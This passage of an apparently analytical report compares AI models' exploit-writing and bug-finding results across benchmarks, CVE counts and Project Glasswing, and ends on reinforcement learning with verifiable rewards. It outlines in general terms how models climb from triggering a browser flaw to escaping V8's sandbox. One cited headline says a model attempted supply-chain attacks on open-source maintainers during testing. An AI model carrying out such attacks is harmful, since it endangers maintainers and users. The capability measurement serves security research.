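Ability may also have risen more gradually than the switch from no successes to all successes in two months suggests. METR's data showed that a model's repeated attempts at one task usually all succeed or all fail, so a single hard task tends to go from never solved to always solved within a release or two, even if ability is rising smoothly. On Irregular's own simulated network attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol already succeeded 94% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 100%. The gap between the two models is 6 points there and 100 points on Zero Energy, largely because Zero Energy's difficulty happens to fall between their abilities.

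Solved ranges are much better evidence of what models can now do than of how fast they are improving. Models solved three ranges between April and December, at least one of them sooner than its builders expected. That is consistent with a faster trend, but also with a jump in the spring followed by several months of progress at the old rate.

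## Exploit writing

A simulated network attack combines many skills, so AISI's ranges can't show which skills improved. Exploit-writing tests are narrower, because the tester gives the model a known flaw and the model only has to write the exploit. In June 2026, Epoch AI used a collection made up mostly of such tests to estimate how many months ahead of the earlier trend Claude Mythos Preview was.

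### A crash, a secret or a ladder

A crash is the easiest result to check. *CyberGym* (2025) contains 1,507 past flaws from 188 software projects. The model gets the code and a written description of the flaw, and has to produce an input that triggers it. An attempt counts only if the input crashes the faulty version and not the repaired one. A crash proves that the flaw is real, but most attackers want to do more than crash the software.

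*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models can write working exploits for 898 past flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code) and 193 in the core of the Linux operating system. The model starts with an input that triggers the flaw and has two hours to build an exploit. To pass, it must submit a secret that it can read only by running code with privileges it shouldn't have. A second AI model then reads the record of the attempt and checks that the exploit used the assigned flaw and not an easier one.

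*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) gives credit for partial progress in exploiting 41 flaws in the browser engine V8. It divides exploitation into 16 rungs in five tiers. The model has to reach the faulty code, trigger the flaw, gain limited control inside V8's protective sandbox, extend that control outside the sandbox, and take over the program to run its own code. An automated checker tests every rung, and on the higher ones it uses random values so that a model can't pass by submitting a fixed value. V8's normal defences stay on, whereas ExploitGym's main results come from runs with defences off. But the model also gets the official fix, which shows where the flaw is.

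The table gives the number of ExploitBench flaws on which some of the models reached each level in at least one of three runs.

| Model | Triggered the flaw | Limited control | Control outside the sandbox | Ran its own code | Mean cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
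| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $1 |

A test that only measured whether a model could trigger the flaw would show Mythos Preview moderately ahead of GPT-5.5, by 37 flaws to 27. But Mythos Preview reached the highest level of exploitation on 18 flaws, while GPT-5.5 reached it on none.

Mythos Preview's runs cost four times as much as GPT-5.5's, so spending could explain some of the gap. Every model had up to 300 turns, thinking and then using one tool in each. The weaker models got stuck with very different numbers of turns left, which suggests that more turns wouldn't have helped them much. With OpenAI's own Codex program as the harness, GPT-5.5 gained limited control on 20 flaws instead of 13 and ran its own code on one, at a fifth of the cost. Extra prompts during the run also helped GPT-5.5 in the middle of the ladder, but they halved Gemini's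 count there. No public model came close to 18 with either the different harness or the extra prompts.

On ExploitGym, the size of Mythos Preview's lead depends on what counts as success. The last column below shows how many of the successful exploits Wang and colleagues could reproduce with standard defences turned on.

| Model | Secrets retrieved | Used the assigned flaw | Also worked with defences on |
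|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |

Mythos Preview retrieved only 8% more secrets than GPT-5.5, but it wrote 31% more exploits for the assigned flaw and more than twice as many exploits that also worked with defences on. The two models therefore look about equal or far apart depending on the measure.

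### Epoch AI's cyber index

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks into one score per model, the Cyber-ECI. The benchmarks include the three tests above, AISI's capture-the-flag tasks and ranges, Irregular's multi-stage attack test CyScenarioBench, several tests that OpenAI runs on its own models, and an Anthropic test on smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency). The easiest, NL2Bash, only requires a model to turn plain instructions into computer commands. Microsoft's CTI-REALM is the only one explicitly about defence.

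The index adapts the method that Epoch AI uses for its general capabilities index. Epoch AI converted the results to percentages and adjusted two benchmarks on which it thought a perfect score was impossible. It then compared each model with a straight line that describes progress since early 2025. The lead in months is the time the line would need to rise to the model's score:

months ahead = (model's score − line's value at release) / (line's rise per month)

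The April version of Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The acceleration of 2024 can't explain either lead, because the line starts in early 2025, after the first reasoning models.

The two intervals overlap, but it doesn't follow that the models may have been equally good. If the line is slightly too low, for example, both leads are too large, and the difference between the models hardly changes. The overlap mostly reflects how hard it is to fix a trend from little more than a year of models. Epoch AI thinks the index "unambiguously" points to a big jump. That seems fair for the direction, since even the bottom of the interval is three months ahead, but a lead of 3 months and a lead of 13 would have quite different implications. (The post represents its authors'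 views and not necessarily those of the whole organisation, as Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes.)

### Two versions with one name

Before this estimate came out, two versions of Mythos Preview were in circulation under the same name. Anthropic had given some testers an early checkpoint, which was very close to GPT-5.5. The version it released on 7 April to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software, was much stronger. Some commentators had argued that Mythos Preview was nothing special because GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of hacking tests. They were often right about the scores, but their argument didn't account for the difference between the two versions.

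AISI's results show how this led people to opposite conclusions. On The Last Ones, the first checkpoint the institute tested did exactly as well as GPT-5.5. The later checkpoint did better and became the first model to clear all the institute's simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. A reader who saw only the first result could reasonably think OpenAI had already caught up.

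Saturated tests made the confusion worse. Two models one unit of ability apart on the S-curve might score 62% and 38% on a test that suits their level, but 98% and 95% on an easy one, where a few faulty tasks could hide even that difference. Mythos Preview had nearly reached the maximum on CyberGym and on Cybench, an older set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, so both tests made it look closer to GPT-5.5 than it was.

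CyberGym became saturated in about a year. The best systems solved around 20% of it when it came out in June 2025. A year later, GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, Claude Mythos 5 (the successor to Mythos Preview) 83.8% and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for security work, 85.6%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), a harder follow-up, uses 920 flaws from 139 projects to test whether an agent can find a flaw, prove that it exists and repair it.

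### What the seven months depend on

According to Epoch AI, much of Mythos Preview's rise on the index comes from big jumps on ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's ranges and the smart-contract test. The first two appeared only in May 2026. The ExploitGym paper covers seven models and the ExploitBench paper nine, most of them recent. That is little data for estimating a test's slope, which is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and the index is sensitive to that estimate. If the estimated slope is half its true value, the same difference in scores will look like twice the difference in ability.

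Removing the new tests wouldn't be a neutral check. The lead would probably shrink, partly because many of the remaining tests are too easy to measure it. Running more of the 2025 models on ExploitGym and ExploitBench would be a better check. Many would score near zero on the hardest parts, but ExploitBench's easier levels could still measure their ability.

Developers also supplied many of the scores. Of the four tests that contribute most, only AISI's ranges have results for Mythos Preview that Anthropic did not produce. For ExploitBench, Anthropic sent the results and transcripts to the benchmark's creators, who verified them. The ExploitGym runs had less outside checking. Normally, two AI judges from different companies assessed each success and a person settled any disagreement, but only a Claude model judged the Claude runs. In an audit of 58 exploits, that judge wrongly accepted 2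 of the 28 that used an unrelated flaw. At a rate of 2 in 58, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be wrong, which is too few to matter much.

Wang and colleagues also write that Mythos Preview had an additional file of prompts, but *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of the same tests, states that all models had identical prompts. If an extra file helped Mythos Preview, some of its lead is due to the prompts rather than the model.

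The smart-contract score is the weakest of the four. Epoch AI describes a benchmark of 405 contracts and gives Mythos Preview 100%, based on Anthropic's statement that the model had exploited every flaw tested. But Anthropic was referring to an updated version with 12 flaws, on which each model had eight attempts. If the older models' scores come from the full set, they aren't directly comparable with Mythos Preview's.

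The assumed maximum score has little effect on the results, at least for ExploitGym. Some of the benchmark's flaws may be impossible to exploit, and the ExploitGym team told Epoch AI that 60% to 70% are probably exploitable. Epoch AI therefore treated 65% as a perfect score, which raises Mythos Preview from 17.5% to 26.9% and GPT-5.5 from 13.4% to 20.6%. On an S-curve with a slope of 1, this changes the gap in ability between them only from 0.32 to 0.35 units. Epoch AI also reports that any maximum of 50% or more gives similar results.

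The assumed maximum score matters much more when scores are near the top of a test. Epoch AI capped CyberGym at 95% because about 5% of its descriptions are too vague, and it suspects the real maximum is lower still. With that cap, the gap between GPT-5.5's 81.8% and GPT-5.5-Cyber's 85.6% is 0.38 units. If the real maximum were 88%, the gap would be 0.99 units. A saturated test therefore provides little reliable information, even after an adjustment.

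Some of the errors make Mythos Preview look worse than it was. ExploitGym stopped it after two hours, when it was still solving new tasks. Its success on Cooling Tower is missing from the index because AISI did not publish the average number of steps for those runs. These errors make it unwise to treat "seven months" as a precise figure, but AISI separately found that both models were well above its trend, which supports the conclusion that they were ahead.

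### Anthropic's comparison of its own models

The jump looks larger in Anthropic's figures than in Epoch AI's. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, wrote working exploits for 15 ExploitGym flaws. Mythos Preview, from two months later, wrote them for 157. Cheng and colleagues call this kind of ability a "step-change" and report that Mythos Preview reached ExploitBench's top level on 21 of the 41 flaws, counting runs with and without extra prompts together.

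The tenfold increase in two months partly reflects how weak Opus 4.6 was. Mythos Preview solved a little under three times as many tasks as the best earlier model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which solved 54 of the same tasks. Anthropic's models also did not improve steadily from one release to the next. Opus 4.7 is newer than Opus 4.6 but solved only 7 tasks, because it often concluded that a flaw was impossible to exploit and stopped.

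More time would not have closed the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. In runs of up to six hours, Opus 4.6 made almost all its progress in the first 30 minutes and stopped at about 15 exploits. Mythos Preview was still finding new ones after two hours.

Anthropic's smart-contract test guards against memorised answers because all 12 flaws became known after the models' training data ended. Mythos Preview took $35 million in simulated money, about 75% more than the next model. Anthropic calculates that the amount its models take has doubled every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5, compared with every 1.1 months before. These doubling times are a poor measure of the pace of progress because the test has only 12 contracts, which hold very different amounts of money. Exploiting one that holds a lot can raise the total more than exploiting several that hold little.

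### GPT-6 Astra's perfect score

By September, the top score on ExploitBench had also reached the maximum. OpenAI reported 100% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70% for Claude Opus 5. The company tested Astra without its production safeguards, and the released version refuses to write exploits.

The perfect score combines five attempts at each flaw, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, so a model could earn it without succeeding on every attempt. A model that reached the top rung in 60% of its attempts would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries on any one flaw, and about a two-in-three chance of doing so on all 41. Mythos Preview's 18 out of 41 came from three attempts per flaw, so the two results aren't directly comparable, though the extra attempts are unlikely to explain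 such a large difference.

Astra may also have remembered some of the answers, because the flaws are old enough for people to have published explanations of them. OpenAI warns that this may have inflated the result, so it checked with a new test built from 20 serious V8 flaws from June to August 2026 (*Path to Astra*, 2026). On this set, Astra ran its own code in 39% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 5.5%. The 300-turn limit held Sol back, and with fewer restrictions it reached 11.5%.

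The drop from 100% to 39% can't all be attributed to memory, because the new test gives no credit for lower rungs and some of the software flaws it uses may be impossible to exploit fully. Astra still leads Sol on recent flaws, succeeding more than three times as often even when Sol's more favourable figure is used. But the test is small, and the company that built it also sells the model.

Irregular's tests provide some outside support. On FrontierCyber, which uses real software and devices, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. Irregular found improvement on the easy, medium and hard challenges, though neither model solved any in the top category. Many of the challenges require a model to find a flaw as well as exploit it, so they don't measure exploit writing alone.

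### Later models and the old line

Epoch AI's June estimate predates GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, so it doesn't show how many months ahead they are. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the earlier trend in April, the trend would reach that model's level in November 2026. An equally good model would still be four months ahead if released in July and two months ahead if released in September.

ExploitGym and CyScenarioBench give a rough idea of how capable the later models are. Epoch AI confirmed with Irregular that CyScenarioBench scores are comparable between companies, but the ExploitGym scores were measured under different time limits.

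| Model | Released | ExploitGym | CyScenarioBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 17.5% | 29.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 28.4% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 30.3% | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 42.4% | 59% |

On CyScenarioBench, Sol scored slightly below Mythos Preview, which came out three months earlier. If that result were typical, Sol would have been at most about four months ahead of the old trend line, and the lead would have been shrinking. Astra then scored twice as high as Mythos Preview. If Epoch AI's central estimate is right, Astra must have been more than two months ahead of the old line in September, and it needed only five months' worth of ordinary progress over Mythos Preview to restore the full seven-month lead.

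It is harder to tell whether it went beyond that, because converting gaps in ExploitGym scores into months of progress isn't reliable. Epoch AI's figures put Mythos Preview about four months of ordinary progress ahead of GPT-5.5. On the S-curve, with 65% as the maximum, Astra's lead over Mythos 5 is about two and a half times as large as Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5, which would make it worth ten months. But the same method puts Opus 4.6 two and a half years behind Mythos Preview, though it came out only two months earlier.

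Specialised models also make the trend harder to read. GPT-5.5-Cyber reportedly scored 39.5% on ExploitGym in June, well above the newer but more general Sol and close to Astra. A chart that includes it would show a large jump in June and little progress over the summer. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Cyber, which is better at writing exploits and available only to authorised researchers, according to *OpenAI Unveils GPT-6 Cyber* (Abdullahi, 2026). Comparing it with general models would distort the trend in the same way.

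The best general models have therefore stayed above the earlier trend since April. Sol was probably closer to the trend than Mythos Preview, but Astra is probably as far above it as Mythos Preview was, and may be further. Two large advances from two companies within five months fit a faster trend better than a single jump, but an updated index with both models on the same tests would be much stronger evidence.

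## Bug finding

Unlike a test of exploit writing, a test of bug finding needs software with flaws that nobody has pointed out. In June 2026, Epoch AI knew of no such test on source code that could still distinguish between the best models. Most of the evidence therefore comes from counts of flaws found in real software. Those counts rose several-fold during 2026, but so did the effort people put into looking.

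### The record before 2026

In 2024, a model in Google's Big Sleep project became the first AI model to find a previously unknown flaw in real software, according to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a paper from the think tank IAPS. Through most of 2025, developers of such systems reported single- or double-digit numbers of flaws. Then Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, found more than 500 flaws in open-source software.

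In this period DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a public contest in which teams built systems that found and repaired flaws in open-source programs without human help. *ATLANTIS* (2025) reports that the organisers set caps of $50,000 and $85,000 on each team's spending in the final round of June 2025. These caps made the final closer to a fair test of skill than most of the later evidence.

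*FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) compares several systems on 40 flaws from that final. The winner, Team Atlanta, found 29. The newer system, also called FuzzingBrain V2, found 36 at a total cost of $1,786, while its predecessor found 14. Claude Code found 26, so by 2026 a general coding agent not designed for the contest came close to the previous year's winner. The later systems had an advantage, though, because their developers could study the contest before running them. *SoK* (2026), a review based on the organisers' data, found genuine advances but also a persistent gap between what the techniques could do and how reliably whole systems worked.

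### Published flaws in 2026

Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity CVEs published by 21 major organisations, including Microsoft, Apple, Linux and Mozilla. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. In a later update, Epoch AI put the count at around 1,550 for June and 2,500 for July. The highest monthly count before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview was about 490.

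Figures up to the autumn are available for all reporting organisations together, in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities*.

| Month | High or critical CVEs | Multiple of the 2025 average |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 average | 1,634 | 1.0 |
| March 2026 | 2,926 | 1.8 |
| April 2026 | 2,561 | 1.6 |
| May 2026 | 3,247 | 2.0 |
| June 2026 | 4,125 | 2.5 |
| July 2026 | 5,422 | 3.3 |
| August 2026 | 7,045 | 4.3 |
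| September 2026 | 7,749 | 4.7 |
| October 2026 | 8,491 | 5.2 |

The count grew by roughly 30% a month from April to August, then by about 10% a month in September and October. It doesn't seem to be a flood of trivial reports, since high and critical flaws made up 50% of all CVEs in October, compared with 41% in 2025. (The organisations mostly rate the severity of their own flaws, so this is only a rough check.)

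The March figure was already well above the 2025 average before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. Epoch AI notes that people were using the model to look for bugs before the announcement, which may have contributed.

CVE counts are an awkward measure of skill, even before accounting for spending. CVEs are dated by publication, which can be months after discovery. Organisations also count bugs differently. Linux issued thousands of CVEs for routine fixes after it began assigning its own in 2024, whereas Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that three CVEs for one version of Firefox covered 316 separate bugs.

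CVEs are also hard to trace back to a model. In an early count, VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, found 75 CVEs that mentioned Anthropic. Forty credited Anthropic's researchers, and only one named Project Glasswing.

### Project Glasswing

The rise in CVEs is hard to interpret mainly because Project Glasswing began on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the search for bugs grew much larger just as a better model arrived. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free credits for using the model, and about 50 organisations started searching their code at the same time. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) announced the programme's extension to about 150 more organisations. OpenAI had started a similar programme in May.

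Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that its partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first weeks, and that several said they were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. But neither figure is adjusted for how much more the partners were searching.

The credits were large enough to substantially increase the number of flaws found. *Look Here, Then Decide* (2026) cites an OpenAI search that found 948 flaws in Linux for about $1.2 million, or roughly $1,270 each. At that price, the $100 million in credits would pay for finding about 79,000 flaws. The real number would be far lower, because partners may not use all their credits and flaws get harder to find as a search goes on. IAPS estimates that Mythos Preview also costs about five times as much to run as Opus 4.6, so the credits bought only as much running time as $20 million would on the older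 model.

### Searches and hit rates

The simplest way to separate skill from spending is

finds = searches × hit rate

A search is one run of a model over a piece of code, and the hit rate is the share of searches that turn up a real flaw. Suppose a model has a hit rate of 2%, another 8% of its searches produce a false report, and a person needs two hours to check each report. The table shows what happens when one thing changes at a time. All the numbers are invented.

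| | Searches | Real flaws | False reports | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 20 | 80 | 200 hours |
| Ten times the budget | 10,000 | 200 | 800 | 2,000 hours |
| Twice the hit rate | 1,000 | 40 | 80 | 240 hours |
| False reports cut to 0.5% of searches | 1,000 | 20 | 5 | 50 hours |

With ten times the budget, the same model finds ten times as many flaws. Doubling a model's hit rate would be an impressive improvement, but it would only double the count. Extra spending alone could have produced the rises that Epoch AI measured in April and May, which required only 2.4 and 3.6 times as many successful searches by the 21 organisations.

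The improvement in the last row of the table may be the most useful in practice, even though it doesn't make the model better at spotting flaws. A team with 200 hours for checking can get through 100 reports. At the starting point, 20 of those are real. With the lower rate of false reports, 80 are real, four times as many, as long as the team pays for 4,000 searches.

False-report rates vary widely in practice. *Look Here, Then Decide* describes an earlier case in which a leading model, used without a harness, found an unknown flaw in an operating system's core with a signal-to-noise ratio of about 1 to 50. At two hours a report, that is about 100 hours of checking for one flaw. In January, *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) tested tools on 24 open-source projects or modules and still found that many of the specialised ones raised mostly false alarms. In October,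 *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) ran 24 set-ups in one harness and measured false-report rates between 5.5% and 34.5%. These tests used different code, so the figures don't form a trend, but they show how much the choice of model and harness can change the time people spend checking reports.

Mythos Preview seems to do well on this measure. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with it and had 1,752 of the apparently serious findings checked, mostly by outside security firms. Of these, 90.6% were real flaws, and 62.4% were both real and as serious as the model had claimed. XBOW, another security company, praised the model's precision relative to the number of tokens it used, a comparison that at least partly accounts for spending.

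People can't check and patch flaws as fast as AI finds them. By 22 May, Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75. Most were still within the usual 90-day disclosure window, but some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. If checking and patching are the bottleneck, the number of published flaws depends partly on how many people do that work, which may be one reason its growth slowed in the autumn.

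### Firefox, Palo Alto Networks and curl

Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in a typical month of 2025, 60 to 70 in February and March 2026, and 423 in April. Mythos Preview found 271 of the April bugs in testing for Firefox 150, and outsiders reported 41. The other 111 were split roughly equally among bugs Mythos Preview found in other releases, bugs other models found, and bugs found by techniques such as fuzzing, which feeds software huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks.

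Mythos Preview therefore accounts for about 308 of the 423. The other models and the older techniques each contributed around 37, which is more than Mozilla used to fix in a month from all sources. So finds made without Mythos Preview also increased, which suggests that part of the April spike came from people looking harder.

The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* compares the 271 bugs with the 22 that Claude Opus 4.6 had found for an earlier version, a twelvefold increase. The two models didn't work under equal conditions, because the harness and probably the number of searches changed too. After Anthropic sent an initial batch of bugs in February, Mozilla built its own harness, tuned it with Opus 4.6, spread the work over many machines and then switched to Mythos Preview. Mozilla credits both more capable models and better techniques for using them.

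Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs high severity. It bases this rating on the kind of crash, usually without building an exploit, so some of those bugs may be impossible to exploit.

Palo Alto Networks, a security company, also reported large gains. One of its releases contained over five times as many patches as usual, according to Anthropic. The company said the newest models had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into one's own systems) in under three weeks. That claim covered OpenAI's models as well as Mythos Preview, so it is weak evidence of a jump at one model release. Epoch AI cautions that Glasswing partners received free credits and are not entirely neutral.

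The experience was very different for curl, a small data-transfer program that runs in billions of devices. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), lead developer Daniel Stenberg describes how someone with access to Mythos Preview scanned curl's 176,000 lines of code for him. The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg's team accepted one, of low severity. Three were false positives, and the last was an ordinary bug with no security consequences. Epoch AI counts all four rejected claims as false positives. The report also described about twenty ordinary bugs, with hardly any mistakes.

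Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos Preview was "primarily marketing". Other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, and he saw no sign that the model found more advanced flaws. He also pointed out that the earlier tools had easier bugs to find. In the formula, every fix lowers the hit rate of the next search.

That explanation is not enough, because curl still had flaws to find. AISLE, a company that sells AI bug finding, later scanned the corrected code and reported six more flaws that received CVEs. Mythos Preview's scan had missed them, which is evidence that it doesn't find every flaw. The result doesn't show that AISLE's system is better for the same money, because Mythos Preview's result came from a single scan and nobody has published what either search cost.

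The Firefox and curl results are both consistent with the same modest improvement in the models' skill. Firefox is far larger than curl and had been searched much less with AI agents, so a new search could find bugs that had built up over fifteen or twenty years. The first thorough search of such a backlog finds many bugs, and later searches find fewer even if the models keep improving.

### AISLE's test of small models

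In AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort made the best-known argument that Mythos Preview was unnecessary for finding bugs. Fort extracted the relevant code for flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave it to eight small, cheap models. All eight, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens, recognised a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. Only one fully explained a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, a related system.

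The models didn't have to decide where to look, which is most of the work in a large codebase. Fort acknowledges this and says the tests are narrower than a search of a whole project. He argues that a well-designed system can narrow the search, after which a cheap model is good enough.

After a reader's challenge, Fort also checked for false alarms by giving six models both the flawed FreeBSD code and the repaired version, three times each. The models reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the flawed code, but also in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. Only one model was right every time.

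Recognising flaws is useful only if the model, or the system around it, can also rule out sound code. Suppose ten of the 10,000 functions in a codebase contain a serious flaw. A model that flags all ten and two-thirds of the sound functions would raise 6,670 alarms, and checking them at two hours each would take one person more than six years. Ordinary code should cause fewer false alarms than code that closely resembles a known flaw, but even a 5% rate would produce about 500.

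*Needles and haystacks* (2026), from the code-scanning vendor Semgrep, measured how much the narrowing matters. It gave five models the same two flaws, eight times each, without AISLE's hints. When the models had to search the whole file, they named the right function as their main finding in only 3 of 80 runs. Opus 4.6 failed to do so in all eight of its runs on the FreeBSD flaw. When Semgrep gave it just the faulty function, it identified the flaw and part of how it worked in all eight runs. Vidoc Security, another vendor, disputes the broader conclusion and claims that public models can reproduce or make progress on several of the showcased finds.

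Semgrep couldn't run Mythos Preview, so its test doesn't show that the model would have done better under the same conditions. Eight attempts is also very few. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for under $20,000 in total, and found this flaw along with several dozen others. If a model finds the flaw in one of every thousand runs on average, there is a 99% chance that eight runs will all miss it.

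AISLE's record on real software supports its case better than the test does. Since mid-2025 it has used models from several companies to find over 180 flaws that received CVEs, in more than 30 projects. Earlier models could evidently find serious flaws if someone built a good system and paid for the searches. Epoch AI reached a similar view in June. It thought Mythos Preview's advantage in bug finding probably lay in fewer false positives and better judgement of severity, and that its advantage at a fixed budget was unclear.

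### GPT-6 Astra on real systems

The results of Irregular's September evaluation of GPT-6 Astra are harder to explain by more searching. The table shows the FrontierCyber results by predicted difficulty. FrontierCyber has no planted flaws, and both models ran on the same version.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
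| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra found several previously unknown flaws that Sol had missed, in widely used software and on phones. Irregular also calculates that, at the same price per token, Astra's successful runs cost substantially less than Sol's, so Astra probably did not do better simply by using more tokens.

Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so Irregular's difficulty labels evidently didn't predict which challenges would be difficult for that model. The large gain on easy challenges may therefore be weak evidence about simple bugs in general.

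Part of the gain probably comes from Astra's better exploit writing, since some challenges can be solved by exploiting a known flaw. Two models released two months apart by one company are also too little evidence to tell whether bug finding is ahead of its earlier trend.

### Comparing models at a fixed budget

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (November 2026) comes close to the right design. It gave each model 3 million output tokens for each of 12 parts of Windows and counted the distinct bugs. Grok found 18 bugs with the first million tokens per target, 6 more with the second million and 1 more with the third. OpenAI's Sol found 51 with the first million and 116 with all 3 million.

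At a third of the budget, Sol was 2.8 times as productive as Grok, and at the full budget it was 4.6 times as productive. Grok had almost stopped finding new bugs, so giving it ten times the budget would probably have added little. The simple formula fails for a model in that position, because additional searches mostly turn up the same bugs again or nothing at all. A more skilled model can still find bugs that the weaker one would miss even with more money.

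The same number of tokens costs different amounts on different models, however. Sol's first 51 bugs cost about $29 each, while DeepSeek's model was the cheapest, at $11 per bug. A defender with a fixed budget might prefer the cheaper model for a first pass.

An Anthropic test described by Epoch AI allows a rough comparison between model generations. Claude Opus 4.8 caused a crash 61.5% of the time, Mythos Preview 76.7% and Mythos 5 80%. These gaps are much smaller than those in exploit writing.

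Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) tested many models on a single kind of web flaw, which lets one user open another user's records. Opus 4.7 found 23.5% of the known flaws for $18.60 a run, Opus 4.8 found 14.3% for $17.61, and Opus 5 found 38.2% for $22.23. Opus 5 therefore found 1.6 times the share that Opus 4.7 did, for 20% more money. Mythos found only 13.9%, but Semgrep had to run it in Anthropic's own security product and scored its results differently. GPT-5.6 Sol's share varied by a factor of 6.5 across three harnesses, a bigger difference than between any two models.

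A test that could settle the dispute would have to combine the strengths of these:

1. The testers would use whole programs, without hints, and flaws that became public only after every model's training data ended.
2. They would run old models alongside new ones, perhaps one leading model for every few months since early 2025, so that there was an earlier trend to compare with.
3. Each model would get the same budget, measured once in tokens and once in money, and the testers would record its finds at several points along the way.
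4. Every model would run in one common harness and also in the best harness available for it.
5. Reviewers who didn't know which model had written a report would confirm it, merge duplicates and record the hours they spent on false ones.

The test would also need to yield many more bugs than most current tests do. In *SWE-Test* (2026), five models had 12 hours on each program and together found 13 distinct bugs; the best model found seven. A count of 50 typically varies by about seven in either direction by chance, so models that found 50 and 60 bugs could easily be equally good.

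The most revealing run would give Opus 4.6 ten times Mythos Preview's budget. If it found nearly every bug Mythos Preview finds, with a similar number of false reports, spending could explain most of the spring's rise. If it stopped finding new bugs early in the run, as Grok did on Windows, the better model would explain much more of the rise.

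## Why these kinds of work moved first

A program can check the results of coding, exploit writing and mathematics, unlike those of most office work. Coding also earns AI companies a lot of money. Either fact could explain why measured progress is fastest in these fields. If checking matters most, work that is easy to check should improve quickly even when it earns little. Progress driven mainly by money should instead be fastest where customers pay the most, even if good results are hard to recognise.

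### Training with a verifiable reward

A language model first learns from huge amounts of text. Companies then train it further with reinforcement learning. A verifiable reward is one that a program can compute. For a coding agent, a typical round of training goes like this:

1. The model receives a task, such as a bug report and the project's code.
2. It makes several separate attempts, which differ because it chooses its words partly at random.
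3. A program runs the project's tests on each attempt and gives 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure.
4. The training software compares each reward with the average for the group.
5. It adjusts the model so that the behaviour in the better attempts becomes more likely and the behaviour in the worse ones less likely.

*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of these methods, describes a common version called GRPO, which scores each attempt relative to its group:

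advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each passing attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

A model therefore learns most from tasks it sometimes solves. If each attempt has a 1% chance of passing, only about 8% of groups of eight attempts contain both a pass and a failure. At 10% the share is 57%, and at 25% it is 90%. Progress on a hard kind of work can start very slowly and speed up once the model solves some of the tasks, even if the training method stays the same.

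Software is a rich source of such tasks. Every past bug fix in a public project provides a faulty version, a repaired version and often a test that distinguishes the two. *CodeMidas* (2026) generates the tests automatically, so its training doesn't depend on tests written by programmers. Security flaws provide similar tasks. With a crash test like CyberGym's, nobody has to judge whether the model's explanation is convincing.

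The AI researcher Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposes as a general rule that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five properties that help:

- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking one takes seconds.
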